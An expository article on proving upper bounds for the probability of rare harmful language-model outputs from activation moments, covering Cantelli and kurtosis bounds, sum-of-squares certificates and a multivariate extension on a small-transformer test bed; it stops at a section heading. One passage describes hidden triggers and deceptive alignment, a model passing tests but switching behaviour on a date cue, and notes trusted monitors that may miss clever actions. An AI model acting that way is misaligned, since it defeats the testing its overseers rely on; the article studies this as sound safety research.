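# Upper bounds on the probability of rare harmful AI outputs from activation moments

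## What would it mean to bound the probability of a rare harmful output?

Low probability estimation is the task of working out how often a machine learning model produces a specified kind of output when that output is too rare to show up in ordinary testing. The output is usually harmful, such as usable instructions for a weapon or a flaw deliberately planted in code. Most researchers working on this look for an estimate, a best guess at the true rate. An upper bound, a number that the true rate cannot exceed, is a more demanding goal.

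One possible way to get an upper bound uses the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes at each layer between input and output. The averages of those numbers, and of their squares and products, limit how often extreme combinations of them can occur. Mathematicians have studied this kind of inference, called the moment problem, since the nineteenth century, and computers can now solve many versions of it by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. Whether the resulting bound is useful for a language model depends on how anyone could know the averages for certain, and on how far the bound is above the true rate.

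### The formal problem

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, build the problem from a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x); an input distribution D, which is an exact rule for drawing random inputs; and a test C, which returns 1 if an output is of the bad kind and 0 otherwise. The unknown quantity is

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

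The event inside the brackets is the failure event. Chatbots normally add randomness to their answers, so the same input can fail on one run and pass on another. This changes little, because we can treat the random bits as an extra part of the input, which makes the model deterministic again (Hilton, 2025, *Low probability estimation*).

The test C is a harm detector. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did their work), uses the example of an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. C should flag any action that would cause large-scale harm. The center's default plan is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine each action. The trusted system would have extra time and could question the stronger system and run experiments. Such a detector could miss a harmful action too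 clever for it to recognise, or raise so many false alarms that they far outnumber the real cases. The center writes that it does not yet know how to build a detector free of these faults. Any bound on p is a bound on how often C returns 1, so how well it bounds the probability of harm depends on how well C detects harm.

A yes-or-no test also discards information, because it gives the same result for every clean run, however close the model came to failing. A score can record how close each run came. The score s(x) is a single number computed from the model on input x, defined so that failure occurs exactly when s(x) reaches a threshold. A detector that grades outputs for dangerousness and raises an alarm above a certain grade already works this way.

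### Moments

A moment is the average of a power of a random quantity, or of a product of powers of several random quantities. Suppose five equally likely inputs give scores of −9, −7, −6, −5 and −3, and failure occurs at 0. The first moment is the mean, here −6. The scores deviate from it by −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. The variance is the average squared deviation, (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/5 = 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 2, and measures the typical spread in the same units as the score. The failure threshold is 6 points, or three standard deviations, above the mean.

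Higher powers give more weight to extreme values. The average fourth power of the deviations is (81 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 81)/5 = 32.8. Dividing this by the squared variance, 16, gives the kurtosis, 2.05. A Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3, and heavy-tailed distributions have higher kurtosis.

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations. If some activation takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the same five inputs, its deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and its covariance with the score is (6 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 6)/5 = 2.8. The positive sign means that the two tend to rise together. A layer with 512 activations has 512 means and 131,328 distinct variances and covariances, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

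Moments such as the mean and variance do not determine how often failure occurs. The five scores above never reach 0. A Gaussian score with the same mean and variance reaches 0 with probability 0.00135. A score that equals 0 with probability 0.1 and −6⅔ otherwise also has mean −6 and variance 4, but it fails 10% of the time. The mean and variance alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a valid upper bound must cover the worst of them.

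### Why very small probabilities matter

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give two reasons why a failure that never occurs in testing can still occur in use. The first is scale, since evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. The second is distribution shift, meaning that users send different queries from those in the test. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect scale alone to make events that nobody saw during development prominent in deployment.

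A single bound accounts for both reasons. Suppose the model will handle N inputs in deployment, each drawn from a distribution that makes no input more than R times as likely as the input distribution does. The probability of failure on each use is the sum of the deployment probabilities of all the failing inputs. Each of those probabilities is at most R times the same input's probability under the input distribution, so the sum is at most R·p. The expected number of failures over N uses is then at most N·R·p, even if the uses are not independent, because expected values add either way.

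Suppose a firm plans to run an AI coding agent on a million tasks (N = 10⁶). It allows for R = 10 and will accept an expected 0.1 failures across the run, which also keeps the probability of at least one failure to 10% or less. It needs N·R·p ≤ 0.1, so p must be at most 0.1/(10⁶ × 10) = 10⁻⁸. A proven bound of 10⁻⁴ would allow up to a thousand expected failures.

A mass-market chatbot needs a much smaller p. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If we assume each user sends three queries a day, that makes about 10¹² queries a year, and the same R and tolerance would require p ≤ 10⁻¹⁴. Harmful answers can be frequent even without any shift (R = 1). Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a million queries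 a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, which comes to one harmful answer a day on average.

R is harder to estimate than N, because a developer can forecast traffic reasonably well, but there is no natural limit on how much likelier a particular input may become. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a query, with no hostile intent, can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a change in how people phrase their queries may matter a good deal. The formula covers drift in ordinary use, but it offers little against an attacker who has already found an input that produces a harmful output. An attacker who always sends the same prompt of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) gives that prompt a probability of 1, while an input distribution that draws each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000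 gives it a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. R is then about 10⁹⁴, and no bound that anyone could hope to prove would make N·R·p small.

The researchers behind low probability estimation also care particularly about hidden triggers, which are rare input conditions under which a model switches to behaviour it otherwise never shows. Hilton imagines a model that behaves normally unless its input shows that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers might try to forge newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model could spot the inconsistencies. If a model produces the trigger behaviour deliberately, while passing every test as a well-behaved system would, this is usually called deceptive alignment.

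The proposed answer is to choose the input distribution carefully. Hilton suggests randomising whatever the testers cannot get right, such as the name of the president, in the hope that a tiny fraction of the random documents will be convincing. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* generalises this to an input distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input at least some probability. The testers then ask whether p on this distribution is zero for practical purposes or merely very small. The Alignment Research Center admits that the trigger might be an input the testers cannot produce even by luck, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that somebody will publish later.

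### Why plain sampling stops

The obvious way to measure p is to run the model on n random inputs and count the failures. This works well when p is well above 1/n. When p is much smaller than 1/n, the count is almost always zero, and Wu and Hilton point out that a researcher can't tell from a count of zero whether p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Seeing zero failures still supports an upper limit on the probability of failure. If the true probability is p, n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. This drops to 5% when np equals −ln 0.05, or about 3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If p is 3/n or more, the chance that all n runs pass and mislead the tester is at most 5%.

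The coding firm wants p ≤ 10⁻⁸, so it needs 3 × 10⁸ clean runs, which is 300 times the number of tasks it plans to run. If it tolerates δ expected failures, it needs n = 3·N·R/δ clean runs. This is 3R/δ times the size of its deployment, however large the deployment is. Faster computers do not help much, since they tend to make the deployment bigger too. Any practical method for certifying that harm is rare has to use more information from each run than whether it passed or failed, or get information from somewhere other than runs.

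### Four kinds of statement

It matters a good deal which kind of claim someone is making about p, because the kinds fail in different ways.

An estimate is a best guess, with no guarantee that the true probability lies above or below it. For example, one could fit a bell curve to a few thousand scores and use the share of the curve beyond the threshold as the estimate. If the real scores have a heavier tail than the curve, the estimate may be too low by a factor of a thousand, and the calculation will not reveal the error. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) call the results of their own estimator diagnostic evidence and say that the estimator is not a method of formal safety certification.

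A lower bound on p is easy to prove once someone has found a failing input x, because p is at least D(x), the probability of that input. Anyone can calculate D(x) if the input distribution is formally specified. Adversarial search, which deliberately looks for inputs that trigger the failure event, produces lower bounds of this kind. If the search finds nothing, the lower bound is zero, which is true of any probability.

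The 3/n rule gives an upper bound at 95% confidence. It requires the runs to be independent draws from the input distribution, but it assumes nothing about the inside of the model. It leaves a 5% risk that the tester was lucky. A tester can reduce that risk but not remove it, and reducing it loosens the bound. Moving to 99.9% confidence, for example, raises the bound from 3/n to about 7/n.

Finally, some upper bounds, including moment bounds, are certain to hold if their premises are true. A moment bound is the largest failure probability that any distribution with the given moments can have, or a proven upper limit on that value. If the moments are correct, the bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution. But someone who estimates the moments from a sample has at best an upper bound at a stated confidence, even if every later step is rigorous.

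### A test bed with known answers

Finding out how loose an upper bound is requires cases where someone has already measured p by brute force. Wu and Hilton (ICLR 2025) built a collection of such cases to compare ways of estimating p, including importance sampling, but it works equally well for testing bounds.

Wu and Hilton use three small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each has a width of 512, meaning it represents each position in the text by 512 activations, and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. Chatbots usually pick the next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Wu and Hilton set the temperature to 0, so the model always outputs the token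 with the highest logit.

The test bed uses an arbitrary target token in place of a harmful output, and failure means that this token gets the highest logit. The natural score is the target's logit minus the largest logit among the other tokens, with a threshold of 0. Parulekar and Liu later used this score on the same test bed. The network computes the logits by normalising its last 512 activations and applying a fixed linear function, so those 512 numbers determine whether failure occurs. This makes the test bed convenient for methods that start from activation moments.

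There are eight input distributions, each producing texts of 21 to 34 tokens. One produces hexadecimal characters, another English words and punctuation, and a third Spanish text. Three use fragments of Python code. Texts from the seventh begin with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continue in capital letters, and those from the last imitate a spelling alphabet ("A for …, R for …") with random words filled in. In all eight, the tokens at different positions are independent, so the texts look like scrambled fragments of real ones.

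For each pairing of model and input distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then randomly picked 256 target tokens whose measured probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. (On hexadecimal text, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so they used them all.) This gave 5,926 known probabilities in total. An estimation method is limited to roughly 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model calls per target, deliberately too few for plain sampling. By the 3/n rule, 65,536 runs in which the target never appears give an upper limit of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, and every target's probability is below that.

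The "known" probabilities are slightly less certain at the bottom of the range. Parulekar and Liu calculate that a token with a true probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 2³² runs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. The error is about 15% at 10⁻⁸ and about 5% at 10⁻⁷. These errors hardly matter for judging an upper bound unless the bound is within about a factor of two of the true probability.

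A more serious limitation is that the test bed is far from real harm. Wu and Hilton say that single-token outputs at temperature 0 are unrealistic, because a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. The behaviour that worries people involves long generated text, or a model acting in the world over many steps. The formal problem can cover some of this. For example, one could define "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, shown the code and asked about bugs, ends its reply with "yes". The test bed includes no such events. Its inputs also lack the correlations of natural prompts, and Parulekar and Liu caution that nobody has tested whether the patterns they see in 1- to 4-layer models hold at modern scale.

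## How do a few moments of one score give a guaranteed upper limit?

Suppose a developer knows only the exact mean and variance of a score. The worst distribution that fits those two numbers is easier to find if the score is first standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The standardised score X has mean 0 and variance 1, and the failure threshold becomes t, the number of standard deviations it lies above the mean. For the five example scores in the previous section, t is 3.

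Writing E for an average over the input distribution, the one-variable moment problem is:

maximise Pr[X ≥ t] over all distributions with E[X] = 0 and E[X²] = 1.

Because the whole distribution is unknown, an upper bound needs an argument that covers every possible distribution at once. Trying examples only shows that the maximum is at least some value, since an untried distribution could be worse.

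### Cantelli's bound

The failure probability is the average, over the distribution of X, of a step function that is 0 below t and 1 from t onwards. If a curve q(x) lies on or above this step function at every x, its average E[q(X)] is at least as large, so it is an upper bound on the failure probability. When q is a quadratic, we can calculate E[q(X)] from the mean and variance of X alone, whatever the shape of the distribution.

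The parabola q(x) = (x + a)²/(t + a)², with a > 0, does the job. It is a square, so it never falls below 0. It equals 1 at x = t and keeps rising to the right of t. Since E[X] = 0 and E[X²] = 1, its average is

E[q(X)] = (1 + a²)/(t + a)².

Each choice of a gives a valid bound, and we want the smallest. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a(t + a) = 1 + a², which simplifies to a = 1/t. Substituting this back and multiplying top and bottom by t² gives the certificate

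q(x) = (tx + 1)²/(1 + t²)².

Its average is (t²·1 + 2t·0 + 1)/(1 + t²)², which is 1/(1 + t²). So for every distribution with mean 0 and variance 1,

Pr[X ≥ t] ≤ 1/(1 + t²).

This is Cantelli's inequality, named after the Italian mathematician Francesco Paolo Cantelli, who published it in 1928. It is a little stronger than the better-known Chebyshev inequality, which limits the probability of a deviation of t or more standard deviations in either direction to 1/t².

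No argument that uses only the mean and variance, with a parabola or otherwise, can prove a bound below 1/(1 + t²), because such a bound would be false for a score that equals t with probability 1/(1 + t²) and −1/t with probability t²/(1 + t²). This score has the required moments, since its mean is t/(1 + t²) − t/(1 + t²) = 0 and its variance is t²/(1 + t²) + 1/(1 + t²) = 1. It reaches the threshold with probability exactly 1/(1 + t²).

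At t = 3 the bound is 1/10. The distribution that attains it puts probability 0.1 on 3 and 0.9 on −1/3. In the original units these values are 0 and −6⅔, so this is the two-valued score that failed 10% of the time in the earlier comparison.

The certificate also shows that the two-point distribution is the only one that attains the bound. Below the threshold, q equals the step function only at x = −1/t, and at or above it, only at x = t. Any distribution with mass elsewhere therefore has a failure probability strictly below E[q(X)].

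A developer who can prove upper limits on E[X] and E[X²] can use Cantelli's bound without knowing their exact values. The numerator of q expands to t²x² + 2tx + 1, and every coefficient is positive. So if E[X] is at most 0 and E[X²] is at most 1, the average of q is no larger than when they equal 0 and 1, and the bound still holds.

### Certificates for other sets of moments

The same argument works for any list of moments. If the first k moments of X are m₁, …, mₖ, take a polynomial q(x) = λ₀ + λ₁x + … + λₖxᵏ and solve:

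minimise λ₀ + λ₁m₁ + … + λₖmₖ, subject to q(x) ≥ 0 for all x, and q(x) ≥ 1 for all x ≥ t.

Minimising the average of q is called the dual of the original problem. It is a search over polynomials for the lowest proven upper bound, instead of a search over distributions for the highest failure probability. Any polynomial that meets the two conditions is a certificate, so even a poor choice gives a true bound, though a loose one.

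The dual also handles partial information. If a moment is unknown, its coefficient must be zero, because that part of the average can't be computed. If only an upper limit on a moment is known, its coefficient must not be negative. *Bounding probability of small deviation on sum of independent random variables* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2020) points out that additional moments can never make the best bound worse, because each one can only remove candidate distributions.

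The mathematicians Keiiti Isii and Samuel Karlin independently showed in 1960 that the lowest ceiling equals the highest failure probability, provided the moments are not at the very edge of what is possible. At the edge, the score's distribution often has hardly any freedom left. A standardised score with kurtosis 1, for example, must be +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it never reaches a threshold above 1.

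Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, trace the problem to 1874, when the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev posed it without proof. His student Andrei Markov solved it ten years later in his doctoral thesis, using continued fractions. Interest came and went over the next century, and Bertsimas and Popescu quote complaints from the 1980s that the field lacked good general algorithms. For a single variable, they showed that one semidefinite program gives the best bound for any number of known moments. *A Conic Programming Approach to Generalized Tchebycheff Inequalities* (2005) extended the approach from probabilities to averages of piecewise polynomials, which would cover, for example, expected harm that grows as the score moves further past the threshold.

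### From polynomials to matrices

The condition q(x) ≥ 0 is infinitely many inequalities, one for each x, so a computer cannot check them one at a time. Writing q as a sum of squares of polynomials avoids this problem, because such a sum is never negative. Every polynomial in one variable that is never negative can be written as a sum of two squares, as David Hilbert proved in 1888.

Guo and colleagues give a short proof. If the polynomial never changes sign, each real root must occur an even number of times and so contributes a square. The complex roots come in pairs, and each pair contributes a factor of the form (x − a)² + b², which is a sum of two squares. The identity

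(A² + B²)(C² + D²) = (AC + BD)² + (AD − BC)²

then merges all the factors, two at a time, into a single sum of two squares.

The condition q(x) ≥ 1 applies only from t onwards, but a substitution reduces it to the previous case. Put x = t + u². As u runs over all real numbers, x runs over every value from t upwards, so q(t + u²) − 1 must never be negative for any u and is therefore a sum of squares in u. It contains only even powers of u. Collecting terms and replacing u² by x − t gives

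q(x) − 1 = σ₀(x) + (x − t)σ₁(x),

where σ₀ and σ₁ are sums of squares. Anyone can see from this form that q(x) is at least 1 when x ≥ t.

Matrices can describe all sums of squares in a single form. For a polynomial q of degree four, let z be the column of powers (1, x, x²) and write q(x) = zᵀGz, where G is a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix. The entries of G that multiply the same power of x add up to that power's coefficient in q. A symmetric matrix G is positive semidefinite if vᵀGv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalues. If G is positive semidefinite, q can't be negative, because z is one of those vectors. Factoring G as LLᵀ gives the squares explicitly. Conversely, the coefficients of any sum of squares can be assembled into a positive semidefinite G.

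Cantelli's certificate at t = 3 is a small example. It is q(x) = (3x + 1)²/100 = (1 + 6x + 9x²)/100. With z = (1, x), the matrix has rows (1, 3) and (3, 9), all divided by 100. The two 3s add up to the coefficient 6. The eigenvalues are 0 and 0.1, so q is never negative. For the failure region,

q(x) − 1 = [9(x − 3)² + 60(x − 3)]/100,

and neither term is negative once x reaches 3.

A semidefinite program, or SDP, minimises a linear function of some unknowns subject to linear equations and to the requirement that certain matrices of unknowns be positive semidefinite. The search for a certificate has this form because the average of q is linear in q's coefficients, and the equations relating those coefficients to the matrices are also linear. If we know the mean, the variance and an upper limit on the fourth moment, the unknowns are four coefficients (λ₀, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₄), a 3 × 3 matrix for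 q, a 3 × 3 matrix for σ₀ and a 2 × 2 matrix for σ₁. The matrices are symmetric, so there are 19 unknown numbers, which must satisfy ten linear equations.

SDPs are convex, meaning that a point midway between two permitted solutions is also permitted. An algorithm that keeps improving its answer therefore can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the true one. *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard solvers get more than ten digits of accuracy in well under a second on SDPs of this size. For a single score, the answer is exact apart from numerical error, because every non-negative polynomial in one variable is a sum of squares. This is not always true of polynomials in several variables.

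Positive semidefinite matrices can also be used to check the input. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (Hall, 2019) arranges moments in a matrix M whose entry in row i and column j is the average of Xⁱ⁺ʲ, counting rows and columns from 0. For a standard Gaussian, the moments up to the fourth are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 3, so the matrix has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Every real distribution gives a positive semidefinite matrix, because vᵀMv is the average of the square of the polynomial with coefficients v. Reported moments that fail this test therefore cannot all be correct. For a standardised score with skewness (third moment) γ and kurtosis (fourth moment) κ, the determinant of the matrix is κ − γ² − 1, which can't be negative. A score with kurtosis 3 must therefore have a skewness between −√2 and √2.

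### What the fourth moment adds

With two moments, the bound falls only as 1/t². Cantelli's worst-case distribution puts a lot of mass at the threshold, so its kurtosis is t² − 1 + 1/t², or about 8.1 at t = 3. If the developer also knows that the kurtosis is at most 3, this distribution is ruled out, and the true maximum probability must be lower than Cantelli's bound.

Applying Cantelli's inequality to X² instead of X gives a new bound. The mean of X² is 1. Its variance is E[X⁴] − 1, which is at most κ − 1. If X reaches t, then X² reaches t², which is t² − 1 above the mean of X². For t > 1 this is at least (t² − 1)/√(κ − 1) standard deviations, so

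Pr[X ≥ t] ≤ 1/(1 + (t² − 1)²/(κ − 1)) = (κ − 1)/((t² − 1)² + κ − 1).

For large t, this falls as 1/t⁴. The derivation looks wasteful because X² is also large when X is far below the mean, which is the safe side. One might expect a more careful argument to use the fact that only high scores count as failures.

Li and colleagues proved in July 2026 that no such argument exists once t is large enough. They worked out the exact worst case for every threshold above the mean and every limit on the kurtosis, with the skewness unknown. The formula is exact when t is at least ½(√(κ + 3) + √(κ − 1)), which is about 1.93 when κ = 3. For these values of t, the largest possible probability of X ≥ t equals the largest possible probability of a deviation of t or more in either direction.

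The case t = 2, κ = 3 is small enough to check by hand. The formula gives 2/(9 + 2) = 2/11, or about 18.2%. The certificate is q(x) = (3x² − 1)²/121, which is a square. Writing y for x − 2,

q(x) − 1 = (9y⁴ + 72y³ + 210y² + 264y)/121,

and this can't be negative when y ≥ 0. The average of q is at most (9·3 − 6·1 + 1)/121 = 22/121 = 2/11. A distribution with mass 2/11 at 2, about 0.724 at −0.577 and about 0.094 at 0.577 has the right moments and attains the bound. Its skewness is 4/3, close to the limit of √2.

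This certificate needs more than an upper limit on the variance, which was enough for Cantelli's. The coefficient of x² in q is −6/121, so if the true E[X²] were smaller than 1 while E[X⁴] could still be as high as 3, the average of q could rise above 2/11.

For thresholds nearer the mean, the kurtosis may contribute nothing at all. Cantelli's two-point distribution remains a candidate as long as its own fourth moment, t² − 1 + 1/t², does not exceed κ. When κ = 3 this holds for t between about 0.52 and 1.93, and Cantelli's bound cannot be improved there. At t = 1.5, for instance, it gives 31%, while the formula based on X² gives a useless 56%. Even knowing that the kurtosis is exactly 3 doesn't help in this range. An adversary could mix in a tiny amount of mass very far below the mean, which brings the kurtosis up to any required value and hardly changes the failure probability. (Below 0.52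 Li and colleagues have no simple formula, but a threshold that close to the mean has little to do with rare events.)

If the skewness is known too, the bound improves again. Marvin Zelen published formulas for this case, where all four moments are known, in 1954. The table compares his result for zero skewness with the other two bounds, taking κ = 3. In the form shown, Zelen's denominator contains the t² from Cantelli's bound and the extra term from the kurtosis bound.

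| Known about the score | Largest possible Pr[X ≥ t] | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 1/(1 + t²) | 1/5 = 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.0099 |
| Also kurtosis at most κ | 1/(1 + (t² − 1)²/(κ − 1)) | 2/11 = 0.182 | 0.030 | 0.000204 |
| Also kurtosis κ and skewness 0 | 1/(1 + t² + (t² − 1)²/(κ − 1)) | 2/19 = 0.105 | 0.024 | 0.000200 |

At two standard deviations, knowing the kurtosis barely lowers the bound, while also knowing that the skewness is zero cuts it by another 42%. At ten standard deviations, knowing the kurtosis lowers the bound by a factor of almost 50, and knowing that the skewness is zero lowers it by only a further 2%, because (t² − 1)² grows much faster than t². For rare failures, a developer with limited resources should therefore prioritize the fourth moment over the third.

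The formulas can also be solved for the distance at which the bound drops to a chosen probability p. With two moments, this distance is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations. With a kurtosis limit and a small p, it is √(1 + √((κ − 1)(1 − p)/p)). For κ = 3, adding the kurtosis limit reduces the distance from 9.95 to 3.88 standard deviations at p = 1%, and from 31.6 to 6.76 at p = 0.1%.

The coding firm in the earlier example needed p ≤ 10⁻⁸. With only a mean and a variance, its failure threshold would have to be 10,000 standard deviations above the mean score. A kurtosis of at most 3 reduces this to about 119, still far more than the 5.6 or so that a Gaussian score would need. For the mass-market chatbot's 10⁻¹⁴, the kurtosis bound requires roughly 3,760 standard deviations.

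Li and colleagues apply their result to the errors of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier's margin is a number that is positive when the answer is correct and zero or negative when it is wrong. The score in Wu and Hilton's test bed works the same way with the sign reversed, since failure there means that the target token's logit exceeds the largest of the others. The same formula therefore applies, with t equal to the average lead of the largest other logit over the target's, divided by the standard deviation of that lead.

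### From a numerical answer to a proof

SDP solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. The polynomial identities in their output therefore hold only approximately, and a matrix that should have an eigenvalue of exactly 0 may have one of −10⁻¹² instead, so the output is not strictly a proof. These errors matter little for everyday probabilities, but the probabilities here are tiny. An error in the tenth decimal place is 10,000 times as large as a bound of 10⁻¹⁴.

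*Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients* (Peyrl and Parrilo, 2008) describes the usual repair. The method rounds the solver's numbers to fractions, then adjusts the fractions in exact arithmetic until all the linear equations hold exactly. It then checks, also in exact arithmetic, that the adjusted matrices are still positive semidefinite. If they are, the certificate is a proof, regardless of how it was found. *SumsOfSquares.m2* (Cifuentes, Kahle and colleagues) presents a free software package that attempts this conversion automatically.

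Rounding often fails when the bound is the best possible. The optimal q touches the step function, so its matrices have zero eigenvalues, and even a tiny change can make an eigenvalue negative. For example, Cantelli's matrix at t = 3, with rows (1, 3) and (3, 9), has determinant 0. Changing both 3s to 3.0001 makes the determinant about −0.0006, so the matrix is no longer positive semidefinite.

Li and colleagues get round this by asking the solver for a slightly weaker bound, higher than the optimum by a small amount ε. This leaves room for matrices whose eigenvalues are all strictly positive, and these survive rounding. They used an ε of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁶, which is negligible when the bound is 18%. Anyone trying to prove a bound of 10⁻⁸ would need a much smaller ε and a solver with more digits. Where there is a formula for the certificate, as there is for Cantelli's bound and for the kurtosis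 bound at large t, none of this is necessary. The certificate for the kurtosis bound is

q(x) = ((t² − 1)x² − t² + κ)²/((t² − 1)² + κ − 1)²,

and one can write it down with exact fractions for any rational t and κ.

Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. Li and colleagues wrote a checking program of about 370 lines that shares no code with the programs that solve the SDP and round the result. It rejects any certificate file that contains floating-point numbers. It then rebuilds q from its coefficients, compares both sides of each polynomial identity term by term, tests each matrix by exact elimination, and recomputes the bound. If the file also contains a worst-case distribution, the program confirms that it has the right moments and attains the bound.

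This separation mattered because Li and colleagues found their results through a search in which AI agents proposed formulas and certificate shapes. A proposal counted as certified only if the checker passed it. The team also tested the checker on eight kinds of deliberately corrupted certificate, and it rejected them all. Of the 48 combinations of t and κ they tried, 47 passed, including two with a bound weakened by ε. They recorded the remaining one, t = 1/2 and κ = 3/2, as a failure because rounding did not produce a valid certificate.

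These files take the moments as given. For t = 2, the checker confirms that the upper limit of 2/11 follows from a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of at most 3, but it cannot confirm that any actual model's score has those moments.

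## How does the bound extend to a whole vector of activations?

The bounds so far use the moments of a single score. On Wu and Hilton's test bed, that score involves a maximum over the other tokens' logits, so the means and covariances of the activations don't determine its mean and variance. A bound that starts from activation moments therefore has to use the shape of the failure region, the set of activation vectors that make the model output the target.

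### One token as a region of activation space

Let h be the vector of 512 normalised activations from which the network computes its logits. Each token j has a fixed vector of weights wⱼ, and its logit is wⱼ·h. Token t has the top logit when

(wₜ − wⱼ)·h ≥ 0 for every other token j.

This counts ties as failures, which can only raise the probability. A vocabulary of 48,262 gives 48,261 inequalities. Each one holds on a half-space, which is the set of points on one side of a flat boundary, and the failure region is where all the half-spaces overlap. Any such overlap is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

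The next step is to whiten the activation vector h by subtracting its mean μ and rescaling so that its covariance matrix Σ becomes the identity. Then h = μ + Ly, where LLᵀ = Σ and y is the whitened vector. This transformation keeps straight lines straight, so the region stays convex. If some linear combination of activations never varies, Σ has no inverse and the rescaling fails. Some normalisation layers, for example, make one direction redundant by forcing the activations to sum to a constant. Bertsimas and Popescu remove redundant directions before rescaling.

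### The bound for a convex region

Let d be the whitened distance, from the mean to the nearest point of the failure region. For a convex region, the largest failure probability that any distribution with this mean and covariance can have is

1/(1 + d²).

Marshall and Olkin (1960) proved an equivalent result in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequalities*, and Bertsimas and Popescu later gave a new proof in terms of d. The formula is Cantelli's bound with d in place of t. To see why, let v be the point of the region nearest the origin, and draw a flat boundary through v at right angles to the line from the origin to v. The whole region must lie on or beyond this boundary. If it contained a point on the near side, then by convexity it would also contain the line from v to that point, and the part of that line just after v would be closer to the origin than v, which is impossible. Failure therefore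 requires X = v·y/d to be at least d. Since y has been whitened, X has mean 0 and variance 1, so Cantelli's inequality applies.

The following example shows that no smaller upper bound is possible. Let X take Cantelli's two values, d with probability 1/(1 + d²) and −1/d otherwise. When X = d, let y equal v. When X = −1/d, let the components of y perpendicular to v vary symmetrically around zero, uncorrelated with one another, each with variance (1 + d²)/d². This second case has probability d²/(1 + d²), so each of these components has an overall variance of 1. The mean and covariance are then correct, and failure has probability 1/(1 + d²).

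Once we know the best direction, the other 511 directions don't tighten the bound. The covariance matrix is useful because it lets us find the best direction.

### Finding the whitened distance

Substituting h = μ + Ly turns the inequality for token j into aⱼ·y ≥ mⱼ. Here mⱼ = (wⱼ − wₜ)·μ is the average lead of token j's logit over the target's, and aⱼ = Lᵀ(wₜ − wⱼ) is a vector whose length is the standard deviation of that lead. The squared distance d² is the answer to

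minimise |y|², subject to aⱼ·y ≥ mⱼ for every j other than t.

This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic quantity to minimise and linear constraints. It is convex and has only 512 unknowns, so standard software can solve it.

It also has a dual, which gives lower limits on d. Multiplying each inequality by a weight αⱼ ≥ 0 and adding them up gives (Σαⱼaⱼ)·y ≥ Σαⱼmⱼ for any y in the region, so the length of y is at least Σαⱼmⱼ divided by the length of Σαⱼaⱼ. Every choice of weights gives a valid limit, and the best choice gives d itself. The simplest choice puts all the weight on one competitor, and the limit is then that competitor's average lead divided by its standard deviation.

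Suppose a toy model has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and three tokens. The target's logit is h₁ + h₂, token A's is h₂ and token B's is h₁. The target's logit is at least as high as A's when h₁ ≥ 0 and at least as high as B's when h₂ ≥ 0, so the failure region is the quarter of the plane where neither activation is negative. Suppose also that h₁ and h₂ have means −6 and −1, variances 4 and 2, and covariance −2.

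If we consider only A, the threshold is 6/2 = 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the bound is 1/10. If we consider only B, the threshold is 1/√2 standard deviations above the mean, and the bound is 2/3, which is nearly useless. To use both, we whiten by writing h₁ = −6 + 2y₁ and h₂ = −1 − y₁ + y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are uncorrelated with variance 1. The conditions become y₁ ≥ 3 and y₂ ≥ 1 + y₁. The point nearest the origin that satisfies both is (3, 4), so d = 5 and the bound is 1/26, or about 3.8%.

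B helps so much because the covariance is negative. Inputs that raise the target relative to A tend to lower it relative to B. We can check the answer without whitening. The combination 7h₁ + 8h₂ has mean −42 − 8 = −50 and variance 49·4 + 64·2 − 2·56·2 = 100. In a failure, this combination is at least 0, which is five standard deviations above its mean.

The worst-case distribution puts probability 1/26 on (0, 0) and 25/52 on each of two other points, roughly (−7.87, 0.39) and (−4.61, −2.47). It has the stated means, variances and covariance.

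### Reading the bound off the test bed

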